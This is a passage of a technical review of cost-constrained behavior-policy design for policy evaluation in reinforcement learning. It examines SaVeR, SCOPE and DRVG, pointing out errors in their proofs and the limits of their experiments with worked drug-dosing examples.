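The allowance is $0.5+0.1\times0.5=0.55$ per round. Even if the safer action is taken in all the other rounds, the unsafe action's share $x$ must satisfy $0.4(1-x)+x\le0.55$, so it can be at most 25%. At that share, the unsafe action alone contributes $\tfrac19\times0.25/(0.25n)\approx0.111/n$ to the error. A complete plan must also sometimes sample the baseline action, because the target policy uses it, and this brings the total to about $0.117/n$.

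The gap between $0.117/n$ and $0.035/n$ shrinks as $1/n$. ReVar has no constraint, and its gap shrinks at the faster rate of $n^{-3/2}$. No safe collector can achieve that rate here, even if it knows every variance and cost in advance.

The proof in the appendix, which uses $\alpha=0.25$, mistakenly allocates samples in proportion to variances instead of standard deviations and gives 15 for a term that equals about 0.06. The conclusion still holds, because this $\alpha$ limits the unsafe action to half the rounds, well below 89%.

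The same argument applies to any single decision where the constraint rules out the best plan. The variance formula has a unique minimum, so every other fixed set of proportions gives a larger constant in front of $1/n$.

SaVeR does not reach the best safe plan in this example either. It falls back on the baseline when its safety budget runs out, and it never takes the safer action just to build up more budget. The table shows the long-run shares and errors if all costs and variances are known.

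| Plan | Baseline | Safer action | Unsafe action | Error times $n$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best plan without the constraint | 6% | 6% | 89% | 0.035 |
| Best plan within the constraint | 4% | 72% | 24% | 0.117 |
| Target policy, with the baseline as fallback | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.223 |
| SaVeR's rule | 89% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.292 |

Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the safety budget, while each round of the safer action would add 0.15. SaVeR's rule therefore builds up its budget slowly and uses nearly all of it on the unsafe action. Running the target policy whenever the budget allows gives a smaller error, because a third of those rounds use the safer action. With only two actions, as in the drug example, there is no safer alternative to the baseline, and SaVeR's long-run shares of the two actions are the best the constraint permits.

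### The tractability condition

To exclude such cases, Mukherjee and colleagues require the system to be "tractable". Let $b^-$ be the policy with the highest expected cost. With costs in place of their signal, define

$$D=\frac{J_c(b^-)-J_c(\pi_0)}{\alpha\,(H-J_c(\pi_0))}.$$

If a collector alternates between the baseline and this worst policy, the worst policy can have at most a share $1/D$ of the episodes. The condition is

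$$\sqrt n\ \ge\ \frac{D}{C_\sigma D-1}\quad\text{with}\quad C_\sigma D>1,$$

where $C_\sigma$ is in effect the largest share that the best plan gives to any action.

In the hard case, $D=(1-0.5)/0.05=10$ and $C_\sigma=0.89$. The right side of the condition is 1.27, so the condition holds from the second round on. The example therefore counts as tractable, although it was meant to be intractable.

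If the unsafe action's cost drops from 1 to 0.51, every possible plan stays below the allowance of 0.55, so the constraint has no effect. But $D$ falls to 0.2, so $C_\sigma D$ is only 0.18 and the condition fails.

The condition is backwards because of a sign error in its derivation. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a collector needs to run the demanding policy for at least $C_\sigma(n-\sqrt n)$ episodes, while the budget permits at most $n/D$. Requiring the first number to be no larger than the second gives

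$$\sqrt n\,(1-C_\sigma D)\ \ge\ -C_\sigma D.$$

If $C_\sigma D\le1$, this holds for every $n$. If $C_\sigma D>1$, dividing by the negative factor reverses the inequality and gives an upper limit, $\sqrt n\le C_\sigma D/(C_\sigma D-1)$. The printed derivation doesn't reverse the inequality, and it also drops a factor of $C_\sigma$ from the numerator. With both errors corrected, the hard example violates the condition for more than one round and the harmless example satisfies it for any number of rounds, which is the correct result for each.

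In the printed formula, a smaller $\alpha$ reduces the required number of samples, although the accompanying discussion describes an increase. In the hard case, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the right side from 1.27 to 1.14. The corrected condition does become stricter as $\alpha$ shrinks, because $D$ grows. The lower and upper bounds that follow both assume the printed condition.

### The lower bound and its hardness parameter

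For a target policy that chooses all $A$ actions equally often, Theorem 1 states that in the worst case a collector's error exceeds an oracle's by at least an amount of order

$$\max\big\{A^{1/3},\ \kappa^2A^{2/3}\big\}\,n^{-3/2},\qquad \kappa=1+\frac{J_c(\pi_0)-J_c(b_*)}{\alpha\,(H-J_c(\pi_0))},$$

for a single decision, where $b_*$ is the best plan without the constraint. With $S$ states and several steps, $H\sqrt{SA}$ replaces $A^{1/3}$ and its square replaces $A^{2/3}$. The part of the proof that ignores the constraint compares two trees that differ in the reward variance at one place. The best proportions differ between them, and a collector has to spend samples finding out which tree it faces. A second part counts how often a safe collector has to run the baseline.

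Under either of the paper's definitions of $\kappa$, relaxing the constraint from $\alpha=0.1$ to $\alpha=0.2$ makes the hard case easier. Mukherjee and colleagues write that $\kappa$ increases with the risk parameter $\alpha$, which would mean that a looser constraint makes the problem harder. The main text defines $\kappa$ with the signed cost difference. In the hard case, where the best plan's cost is 0.94, this gives $\kappa=-7.8$ at $\alpha=0.1$ and $-3.4$ at $\alpha=0.2$ if the actions' costs stay the same. This is an increase, but the bound depends on $\kappa^2$, so the bound falls. The appendix uses the absolute difference for the policy that the oracle runs. When the oracle runs the best plan, $\kappa$ falls from 9.8 to 5.4, and the bound falls with it.

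A further discrepancy weakens the theorem, since the last line of its proof in the appendix has the minimum of the two terms where the theorem has the maximum. Whenever $|\kappa|\ge1$, that minimum is $A^{1/3}n^{-3/2}$, the known bound for collection without a constraint, so the effect of the constraint disappears.

### Three different yardsticks

The results measure a collector's error against different oracles, so their rates are not directly comparable. The impossibility result for the hard case compares the collector with the best unconstrained plan. Theorem 1 refers to a "safe oracle" that knows the variances but not the average rewards and costs, and that follows the same three-way rule as SaVeR. According to a remark in the appendix, the lower bound applies to an oracle whose exact error is available.

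The upper bound is weaker in this respect. Nobody has a formula for the safe oracle's exact error, so Mukherjee and colleagues derive upper bounds on both SaVeR's error and the oracle's. The two bounds have the same terms of order $1/n$ and differ by at most order $n^{-3/2}\log n$. They report this difference as SaVeR's regret.

This shows that SaVeR's error exceeds an upper bound on the oracle's error by at most that amount. If the oracle's true error is below its bound by an amount of order $1/n$, SaVeR's error may exceed the true error by that additional amount. The bounds leave room for such a gap. Their main term is $B(s_1)^2/n$, with $B$ taken from ReVar's formula, and equals $0.035/n$ in the hard case. The next term has the same order but is more than 100 times as large. The claim that the upper and lower bounds match therefore depends on a conjecture in the appendix that the lower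 bound still holds when error is compared with the oracle's upper bound instead of its true error. On a conference poster, Mukherjee and colleagues claim the optimal rate only for the bandit setting, which involves a single decision.

A method that performed about as well as the safe oracle could still have a larger error than the best safe plan. In the hard case, the oracle follows the rule in the last row of the table above, and its error is about 2.5 times that of the best safe plan for any large $n$.

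The bound also applies only after many steps. For the 15-state tree in the experiments, which has two actions and four steps per episode, the theorem requires about 80 million steps (20 million episodes) at 95% confidence. The constant in the $n^{-3/2}$ term grows as the smallest sampling proportion shrinks, scaling as its $-3/2$ power. In the bandit experiment below, the smallest proportion is about 0.3%, which contributes a factor of about 5,700.

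### How the proof deals with adaptive visit counts

SaVeR's visit counts depend on the rewards and costs it has observed, so the averages may be biased. The proof bounds the squared error directly instead of first showing that the estimate is unbiased. If $N$ is the number of times the collector takes an action, $\mu$ the action's average reward and $\sigma^2$ its variance, Wald's lemma gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^N(r_t-\mu)\Big)^2\Big]=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[N],$$

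even when earlier results determine when the collector stops taking the action. If $N$ is always at least $m$, the average's mean squared error is at most $\sigma^2\mathbb E[N]/m^2$. When the count stays close to its intended value, this is close to $\sigma^2/m$, the usual variance.

For the cautious collector who tried an action once or twice, $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\mathbb E[N]=1.5$ and $m=1$. The bound is 0.375, and the actual mean squared error, which includes bias as well as variance, is 0.1875.

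The proof then adds up the squared errors of the different actions without terms for the correlation between them. Those terms are zero for fixed counts, but adaptive counts can make the errors correlated, so this step needs a justification. Gaussian rewards partly justify it, because their observed variance carries no information about whether the observed average is too high or too low. A collector that adapts only to observed variances therefore causes neither bias nor correlation. SaVeR also reacts to observed costs through the safety budget, so the argument also requires the random variation in costs to be independent of the random variation in rewards. Patients with side effects may well be less likely to recover, which would violate this assumption.

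### Predicted violations

Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the number of "predicted constraint violations", meaning episodes in which the estimated safety budget is negative. SaVeR runs the baseline when this happens, so the number essentially counts fallback episodes. It does not measure how often, or by how much, the true total cost exceeds the allowance.

For a single decision, the leading term of the bound is

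$$\frac{\kappa_2}{2M}\,n,\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-c(\pi_0))}\sum_{a\neq\pi_0}\pi(a)\sigma(a)\,\big|\min\{c(a)-c_{\min},\,c(\pi_0)-c(a)\}\big|,$$

where $c(\pi_0)$ is the cost of the baseline's action, $c_{\min}$ the lowest cost of any action, and $M=\sum_a\pi(a)\sigma(a)$. This second hardness parameter does increase as $\alpha$ shrinks. In the hard case, $\kappa_2=1.67$ and $M=0.188$, so the bound allows $4.4n$ fallback rounds out of $n$, which is no restriction at all.

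The safe oracle's bound has the same leading term. The two bounds differ by at most order $\log n/\sqrt n$ according to the main text, and by order $\log n/n^{3/2}$ according to the appendix. Either way, not knowing the variances adds little to the bound on fallback episodes.

None of the theorems guarantees that the cost constraint holds after every episode. The budget rule limits the total cost, but it depends on valid upper confidence bounds for the costs of all the policies SaVeR has run. Even with valid bounds, the total can exceed the allowance by the cost of one episode.

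### What the analysis assumes

The theory covers a narrower class of systems than the method's description suggests:

- The transition probabilities are known. Only the rewards and costs need estimating, so the uncertainty about where actions lead, which dominates the bounds of Madhow and colleagues, plays no part.
- The baseline always takes the same action in a given state, and its expected cost is known exactly. This excludes the original baseline in the drug example, which randomizes.
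- The system is a tree.
- Rewards and cost signals are Gaussian with bounded averages. Some of the supporting lemmas instead treat individual rewards as bounded, which Gaussian rewards are not.

Mukherjee and colleagues make the Gaussian assumption to simplify the analysis and expect the algorithm to work for any bounded rewards and costs. For other systems they use the tree formula without a guarantee, as in ReVar.

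### Four experiments

The experiments compare SaVeR with an oracle that knows the variances and with a "safe on-policy" method, which runs the target policy while the budget is nonnegative and the baseline policy otherwise. The first two experiments also include SEPEC, Wan and colleagues' fixed design for a single decision. The target policy rarely takes the noisy actions, which favors methods that sample them more often.

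| Experiment | Size | Actions the target policy prefers | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 12 actions | Two, with probability 0.4 each and variance 0.0001 | Ten, sharing probability 0.2, with variance 40 each |
| Movie ratings | 30 actions, 8,000 rounds | Two, with probability 0.4 each | 28, sharing probability 0.2 |
| Tree | 15 states, four levels, two actions | One, with probability 0.95 and variance 0.01 | One, with probability 0.05 and variance 20 |
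| Grid | 16 cells, four directions | Right and down, with probability 0.45 each and variance 0.01 | Left and up, with probability 0.05 each |

In the bandit experiment, the baseline action has an average reward of 0.5, the best action 0.9 and the ten noisy actions between 0.02 and 0.03. The safety signal, which should stay high, has the same averages, so the corresponding costs are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.975. As the number of rounds grew, SaVeR had a lower error than SEPEC and the safe on-policy method. SaVeR kept its safety budget near zero, while the other two methods left much of theirs unused.

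The variance formula makes this plausible. The appendix does not give $\alpha$ for this experiment, but the tree and grid experiments use 0.25. With that value, the target policy is always within the allowance, and running it in every round gives an error of about $8.0/n$. SaVeR's rule would choose the noisy actions in 26% of rounds instead of 20%, reducing the error to about $6.1/n$.

A better safe plan would offset the cost of the noisy actions with the best action, whose cost is only 0.1. The noisy actions could then be used in 60% of the rounds, which would reduce the error to about $2.7/n$. In the appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues explain SaVeR's performance by this kind of offset. But under the rule they describe, the best action would be used in fewer than 0.1% of the rounds, because its reward has almost no noise.

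The movie experiment uses MovieLens, a data set of a million ratings by about 6,000 users. Mukherjee and colleagues simplified the ratings of 128 users for 128 movies and selected 30 movies as the actions. SaVeR again had the lowest error among the methods that do not know the variances.

On both the tree and the grid, SaVeR's error fell below that of the safe on-policy method and eventually matched the oracle's. The theory does not apply to the grid, where several paths lead to the same cell. In both experiments, the learner received the baseline's exact value without running an episode whenever its budget was negative. According to the plots, every method stayed within the cumulative constraint in all four settings.

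Two details make it hard to judge how demanding these tests were. For the movies, the tree and the grid, the appendix assigns "high-cost means" to the noisy actions and calls these actions unsafe. But the original signal is something to keep high, so the noisy actions could have been the safest ones, and the constraint would then hardly interfere with accurate sampling. On the grid, the text describes left and up as noisy, but their printed variance is 0.01, the same as for right and down. If the variances were all equal, sampling left and up more often would help much less.

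## 2025 to 2026: SCOPE, a cost-limited behavior policy computed from earlier logs

SCOPE (Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation) computes its behavior policy from old records before any new data come in. Like SaVeR, it aims for an accurate estimate of the target policy's reward at an acceptable cost. But Chen and colleagues measure that cost against the target policy's own, whereas SaVeR measures it against a known baseline's. Their starting point is

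$$\min_b\ \mathrm{Var}_b\big[\hat J_r(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(b)\le(1+\epsilon)\,J_c(\pi),$$

where $\hat J_r(\pi)$ is the per-decision importance-sampling estimate from one episode and $\epsilon\ge0$ is a tolerance. With $\epsilon=0$, an episode may cost no more on average than an episode of on-policy evaluation.

### Working backwards from the last step

This problem is hard to solve directly, because the effect of an early action on the variance depends on every later choice. SCOPE replaces it with a small problem for each state and step, and solves these from the last step to the first:

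$$\min_{b_h(\cdot\mid s)}\ \sum_a\frac{\pi_h(a\mid s)^2}{b_h(a\mid s)}\,M_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a b_h(a\mid s)\,Q^{c,b}_h(s,a)\le(1+\epsilon)\,V^{c,\pi}_h(s).$$

Here $Q^{c,b}_h(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then following the behavior policy already computed for the later steps, and $V^{c,\pi}_h(s)$ is the target policy's expected remaining cost. $M_h(s,a)$ is the expected square of $r+D$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $D$ is the per-decision estimate of the total reward from later steps.

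Expanding that square gives a recursion. The expected value of $D$ is $Q_h-r$, where $Q_h$ is the target policy's expected reward from this action onwards, so $r^2+2rD$ averages $2rQ_h-r^2$. The remaining term, $D^2$, depends on the next step's $M$:

$$M_h(s,a)=2\,r\,Q_h(s,a)-r^2+\sum_{s',a'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s')^2}{b_{h+1}(a'\mid s')}\,M_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

with $M_H=r^2$ at the last step. The offline-informed method has $\pi$ in place of $\pi^2/b$, because it rates an action as if the target policy made all later choices. SCOPE accounts for the later choices it has already made. Fitted Q evaluation can learn these quantities from separate records of a state, action, reward, cost and next state, so SCOPE needs neither complete episodes nor the old propensities.

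Each term of the objective is a constant divided by a probability, which is a convex function, and the cost limit is linear in the probabilities. A standard solver can therefore find the best solution. The problem is also always feasible. If the limit holds in every state at step $h+1$, then using the target policy's probabilities at step $h$ costs at most

$$\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[c_h(s,a)+(1+\epsilon)\,\mathbb E\big[V^{c,\pi}_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big]\ \le\ (1+\epsilon)\,V^{c,\pi}_h(s),$$

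since costs are never negative.

Theorem 2 states that SCOPE's variance is at most the on-policy variance, from every state and step. The target policy's probabilities are always among the candidates, so SCOPE's variance is no higher than that of a policy that uses them now and SCOPE's choices later. By induction, those later choices give no more variance than the target policy's. The printed proof treats this last comparison as an equality, which would require SCOPE and the target policy to agree at all later steps. Averaging over the initial states gives Theorem 3, which states that the whole policy has at most the on-policy variance and costs at most $(1+\epsilon)J_c(\pi)$.

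### The drug example

Suppose the strong drug always brings a reward of 0.8 and the mild one 0.4. The 50–50 target policy has expected reward 0.60, expected cost 0.30 and an on-policy variance of 0.04 per round. If a behavior policy gives the strong drug with probability $x$, the variance is

$$\frac{0.16}{x}+\frac{0.04}{1-x}-0.36.$$

Without a cost limit, the best choice is $x=2/3$. Every weighted reward then equals 0.6 and the variance is zero, but the expected cost rises to 0.367. With $\epsilon=0$, the expected cost may not exceed 0.30, so $x$ can be at most 0.5. The best choice is then the target policy, so SCOPE offers no improvement over it.

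With $\epsilon=0.1$, SCOPE can raise $x$ to 0.575, and the variance falls to about 0.012. Each round costs 10% more, but reaching the same accuracy takes 31% as many rounds, so the total cost falls by about two thirds.

This large gain depends on the fixed rewards. If the drugs succeed 80% and 40% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success, the on-policy variance is 0.24, and the same tolerance lowers it only to 0.223. The total cost at equal accuracy then rises by 2%. With $\epsilon=0$ the total cost can't rise, because neither the variance nor the cost per round can. For any larger tolerance, Theorem 3 doesn't establish whether the total cost falls or rises.

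Random rewards also invalidate the recursion for $M$ before the last step, but the correction for the offline-informed method works here too, with rewards in place of costs.

### The price of a limit in every state

SCOPE's limits are stricter than the original constraint, which applies only to the total. Suppose a second, equally common group of patients responds the other way round, with a reward of 0.4 from the strong drug and 0.8 from the mild one, at the same costs. Giving the strong drug to two thirds of the first group and one third of the second yields zero variance and an average cost of exactly 0.30, which satisfies the original constraint at $\epsilon=0$. SCOPE's limits rule this policy out because the first group's average cost would be 0.367. SCOPE instead gives the strong drug to half of the first group and a third of the second, which leaves a variance of 0.02 and an average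 cost of 0.267, below the permitted 0.30.

The policy that Chen and colleagues call optimal is optimal only one step at a time, given the later choices. Suppose each patient receives two doses. The first dose has the rewards above, and the second gives a reward of 0.2 with either drug. The costs are the same for both doses, and $\epsilon=0$. At the second dose, SCOPE copies the target policy's 50–50 split, which has no variance but uses up the whole allowance. It therefore has to copy the target policy at the first dose too, and the total variance is 0.04.

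A better plan gives the strong drug 60% of the time at the first dose and 40% at the second. It meets the limit at both steps and has the same total cost as SCOPE's plan, 0.60, but its variance is only 0.0034. Giving up a little accuracy at the second dose allows a much larger gain at the first. SCOPE can't find this plan because it sets the probabilities for the second dose without accounting for how much the cost saved there could improve accuracy at the first.

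### Errors in the old log

Because the behavior policy stays fixed during collection, the new episodes are independent given the old log. The per-decision estimate is therefore unbiased, and the confidence bounds for fixed data apply to the new episodes if the largest possible weight is known in advance. If the old log was collected adaptively, the chosen behavior policy may be worse, but an estimate that uses only the new data remains unbiased.

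Errors in the old log can lead SCOPE to omit an action that does bring reward, which can bias the reward estimate. Even without such errors, SCOPE may skip actions with an expected future reward of zero, such as a strong drug that never works. As with the offline-informed method, this can bias the cost estimate. Data collected by SCOPE may therefore be unsuitable for certifying that the target policy stays within a cost limit.

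The cost guarantee in Theorem 3 assumes exact cost estimates, but a relative limit is less sensitive to some errors because they affect both sides of the inequality. In the earlier example, 24 of 60 strong doses showed a side effect, so the estimated rate was 0.4 when the true rate was 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.1$, SCOPE would then give the strong drug 58% of the time, at a true cost of 0.333, slightly above the permitted 0.33. Under the absolute limit of 0.35, the same error led to a policy with a true cost of 0.43.

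Errors that underestimate an action's cost are more serious. In a log with only four strong doses, there is a 6% chance that none of them shows a side effect. The strong drug's estimated cost is then zero, and SCOPE gives it two thirds of the time even at $\epsilon=0$. The policy's true cost is 0.367, 22% over the limit. Chen and colleagues recommend on-policy evaluation when the log is too small, but they give no test for when it is too small.

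Learning from logs tends to make such errors more dangerous. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that logged data can lead to underestimated costs, and replaces the single cost estimate with an upper confidence bound from several separately trained models. SCOPE would need an upper bound for the behavior policy's cost but a lower bound for the target policy's, because overestimating the target policy's cost loosens the limit. Logs from careful policies may also contain few examples of harm. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for learners that aim for zero violations, where safety estimates get worse as the policy becomes safer and produces fewer violations to learn from.

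A cruder rule needs no cost estimates. If the behavior policy never takes an action with more than $(1+\epsilon)^{1/H}$ times the target policy's probability, then no episode is more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as under the target policy. The expected cost therefore stays within the relative limit, whatever the costs and transition probabilities are. In the drug example with $\epsilon=0.1$, this rule allows the strong drug 55% of the time and halves the variance, to 0.020. Over ten steps, though, it lets the behavior policy raise an action's probability by just under 1% at each step.

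The printed algorithm learns only the target policy's future costs, although the limit contains the behavior policy's. Substituting one for the other is harmless at $\epsilon=0$ because, by the formula behind the Soft-SPIBB theorem, the difference between the two policies' total costs is a sum over visited states, and the limit makes every term at most zero. With a positive tolerance, the substitution permits extra cost at each step. If the drug decision is repeated ten times and $\epsilon=0.1$, the target policy's remaining cost at the first step is 3.0, so the tolerance adds 0.3 to the permitted cost of that one dose, and even "always strong" passes. Across all ten steps, a behavior policy could reach a total cost of 4.43, although the limit is 3.3.

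### When the target policy is unsafe

A relative limit offers no protection if the target policy itself is unsafe. Suppose the target policy gives the strong drug 90% of the time. Its expected cost is 0.46, above the limit of 0.35, and SCOPE allows the behavior policy an expected cost just as high.

An absolute limit would rule out such a behavior policy, but it can also exclude the target policy from the candidates, even when some other policy meets the limit. The proof of Theorem 2 then fails. In this example, the absolute limit of 0.35 allows the strong drug at most 62.5% of the time. With fixed rewards, the variance rises from 0.014 to 0.256. Each patient faces a lower risk of side effects, but reaching the same accuracy takes 18 times as many rounds and causes more than 13 times as many side effects in total. If the drugs succeed at random, the total still roughly doubles.

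If we first use the old log to certify that $J_c(\pi)\le\ell/(1+\epsilon)$, any behavior policy within the relative limit also meets the absolute limit $\ell$. With $\ell=0.35$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the upper confidence bound on the target policy's cost must be at most 0.318.

### Grids and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon=0$ in all their tests of SCOPE. They used grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states and randomly generated rewards and costs, and five robot tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each environment, they drew 1,000 old episodes from 30 policies of varying quality, then evaluated 30 target policies with 30 runs each.

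On the grids, the cost per episode was 0.86 and 0.85 times the on-policy cost under SCOPE, 1.60 and 1.59 times under the offline-informed method, and 1.08 and 1.07 times under robust on-policy sampling. The table gives all results as percentages of the on-policy value.

| Environment | Variance, SCOPE | Cost per episode, SCOPE | Total cost at equal accuracy, SCOPE | Total cost at equal accuracy, offline-informed |
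|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 55 | 86.1 | 47.2 | 73.8 |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 57 | 84.9 | 48.7 | 76.5 |
| Ant | 83.5 | 89.7 | 74.6 | 113.6 |
| Hopper | 59.6 | 93.0 | 55.2 | 82.4 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 77.8 | 87.6 | 68.1 | 101.4 |
| Inverted pendulum | 43.9 | 96.1 | 42.5 | 61.5 |
| Walker | 72.8 | 95.3 | 69.4 | 103.1 |

The total cost is essentially the variance times the cost per episode, and the two grid variances here follow from that relation. The main text reports a 57.5% saving on a grid, but the values used here are the appendix's 52.8% and 51.3%. On the robot tasks, SCOPE saved between 25.4% and 57.5% of the total cost. The offline-informed method had a slightly lower variance on all five tasks, but its episodes cost 40% to 74% more than on-policy ones, so on three tasks its total cost was higher than that of running the target policy.

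These tests were favorable to SCOPE in some respects. On the grids, rewards and costs were random, so the actions worth sampling more often were not systematically the higher-cost ones. In the drug example they are, and SCOPE with $\epsilon=0$ gives no improvement. For the robots, the cost was the size of the control signal, which is in every record, whereas a rare accident might not appear in the old log at all. The reported costs are averages over 30 target policies, so they don't show how often the behavior policy for a single target exceeded its limit. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the 1,000 old episodes.

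### Moving targets and wrong simulators

*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses behavior policies that reduce the variance of return estimates in online learning, where the learner alternates between evaluating its policy and using those estimates to improve it. A cost limit set relative to the target policy would be a weak safeguard here, because the target policy changes with each improvement. If each new target policy had a 10% higher cost than the last, the permitted cost would grow by a factor of 2.6 over ten updates, even though every behavior policy met its limit.

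Chen, Liu and Zhang returned to the design of behavior policies in 2026 with three further colleagues. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, consider a behavior policy designed in a simulator whose transition probabilities differ from the real ones. Importance weights don't contain transition probabilities, so the estimate remains unbiased, but its variance may be much higher than in the simulator. Their method, DRVG, therefore minimizes the variance under the worst transition probabilities in a set $\mathcal P$ that the user specifies:

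$$\min_b\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathrm{Var}_{p,b}\big[\hat J_r(\pi)\big].$$

An inner loop adjusts the transition probabilities to increase the variance, and an outer loop adjusts the behavior policy to reduce it. An optional penalty keeps the worst-case transition probabilities close to those of the original simulator. Unlike SCOPE, this method uses a simulator instead of an old log and has no cost limit.

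For a simple class of policies, Theorem 5.4 proves that after $n$ rounds of the outer loop, the worst-case variance exceeds the best achievable one by at most

$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt n}+\text{the average error of the inner loop},\qquad L=\sqrt2\,B\,\rho^{2H}H^3.$$

$D$ and $B$ measure the size of the parameter set and of the state features, and $\rho$ is the largest importance ratio in a single step. With ten steps, $\rho=2$ and $D=B=1$, reducing the first term to 1 takes about $2\times10^{18}$ rounds. The second term may also be large, because the convergence result for the inner loop shows only that its gradient approaches zero, which can happen at transition probabilities far from the worst case. The theorem therefore guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if some other argument bounds the inner loop's error.

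The experiments used an inventory problem and randomly generated systems with up to 30 states and 15 actions. When each method was tested on the transition probabilities that the inner loop found to be worst for it, DRVG's variance increased least. Behavior policy gradient and robust on-policy sampling both deteriorated more than on-policy evaluation. In a second test, all methods were tested on the transition probabilities chosen to hurt on-policy evaluation, and DRVG had a lower variance than on-policy evaluation. The second test favors the other methods because only on-policy evaluation was tested on its own worst case.

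An inaccurate simulator threatens the cost limit more than the reward estimate, because a behavior policy's expected cost depends on which states its actions lead to. SCOPE does not protect against simulator errors, and Chen and colleagues did not add a cost limit to DRVG. The cap of $(1+\epsilon)^{1/H}$ on each probability ratio would maintain the relative cost limit under any transition probabilities. But the set of parameters that satisfy the cap may not be convex, and Theorem 5.4 requires a convex set.
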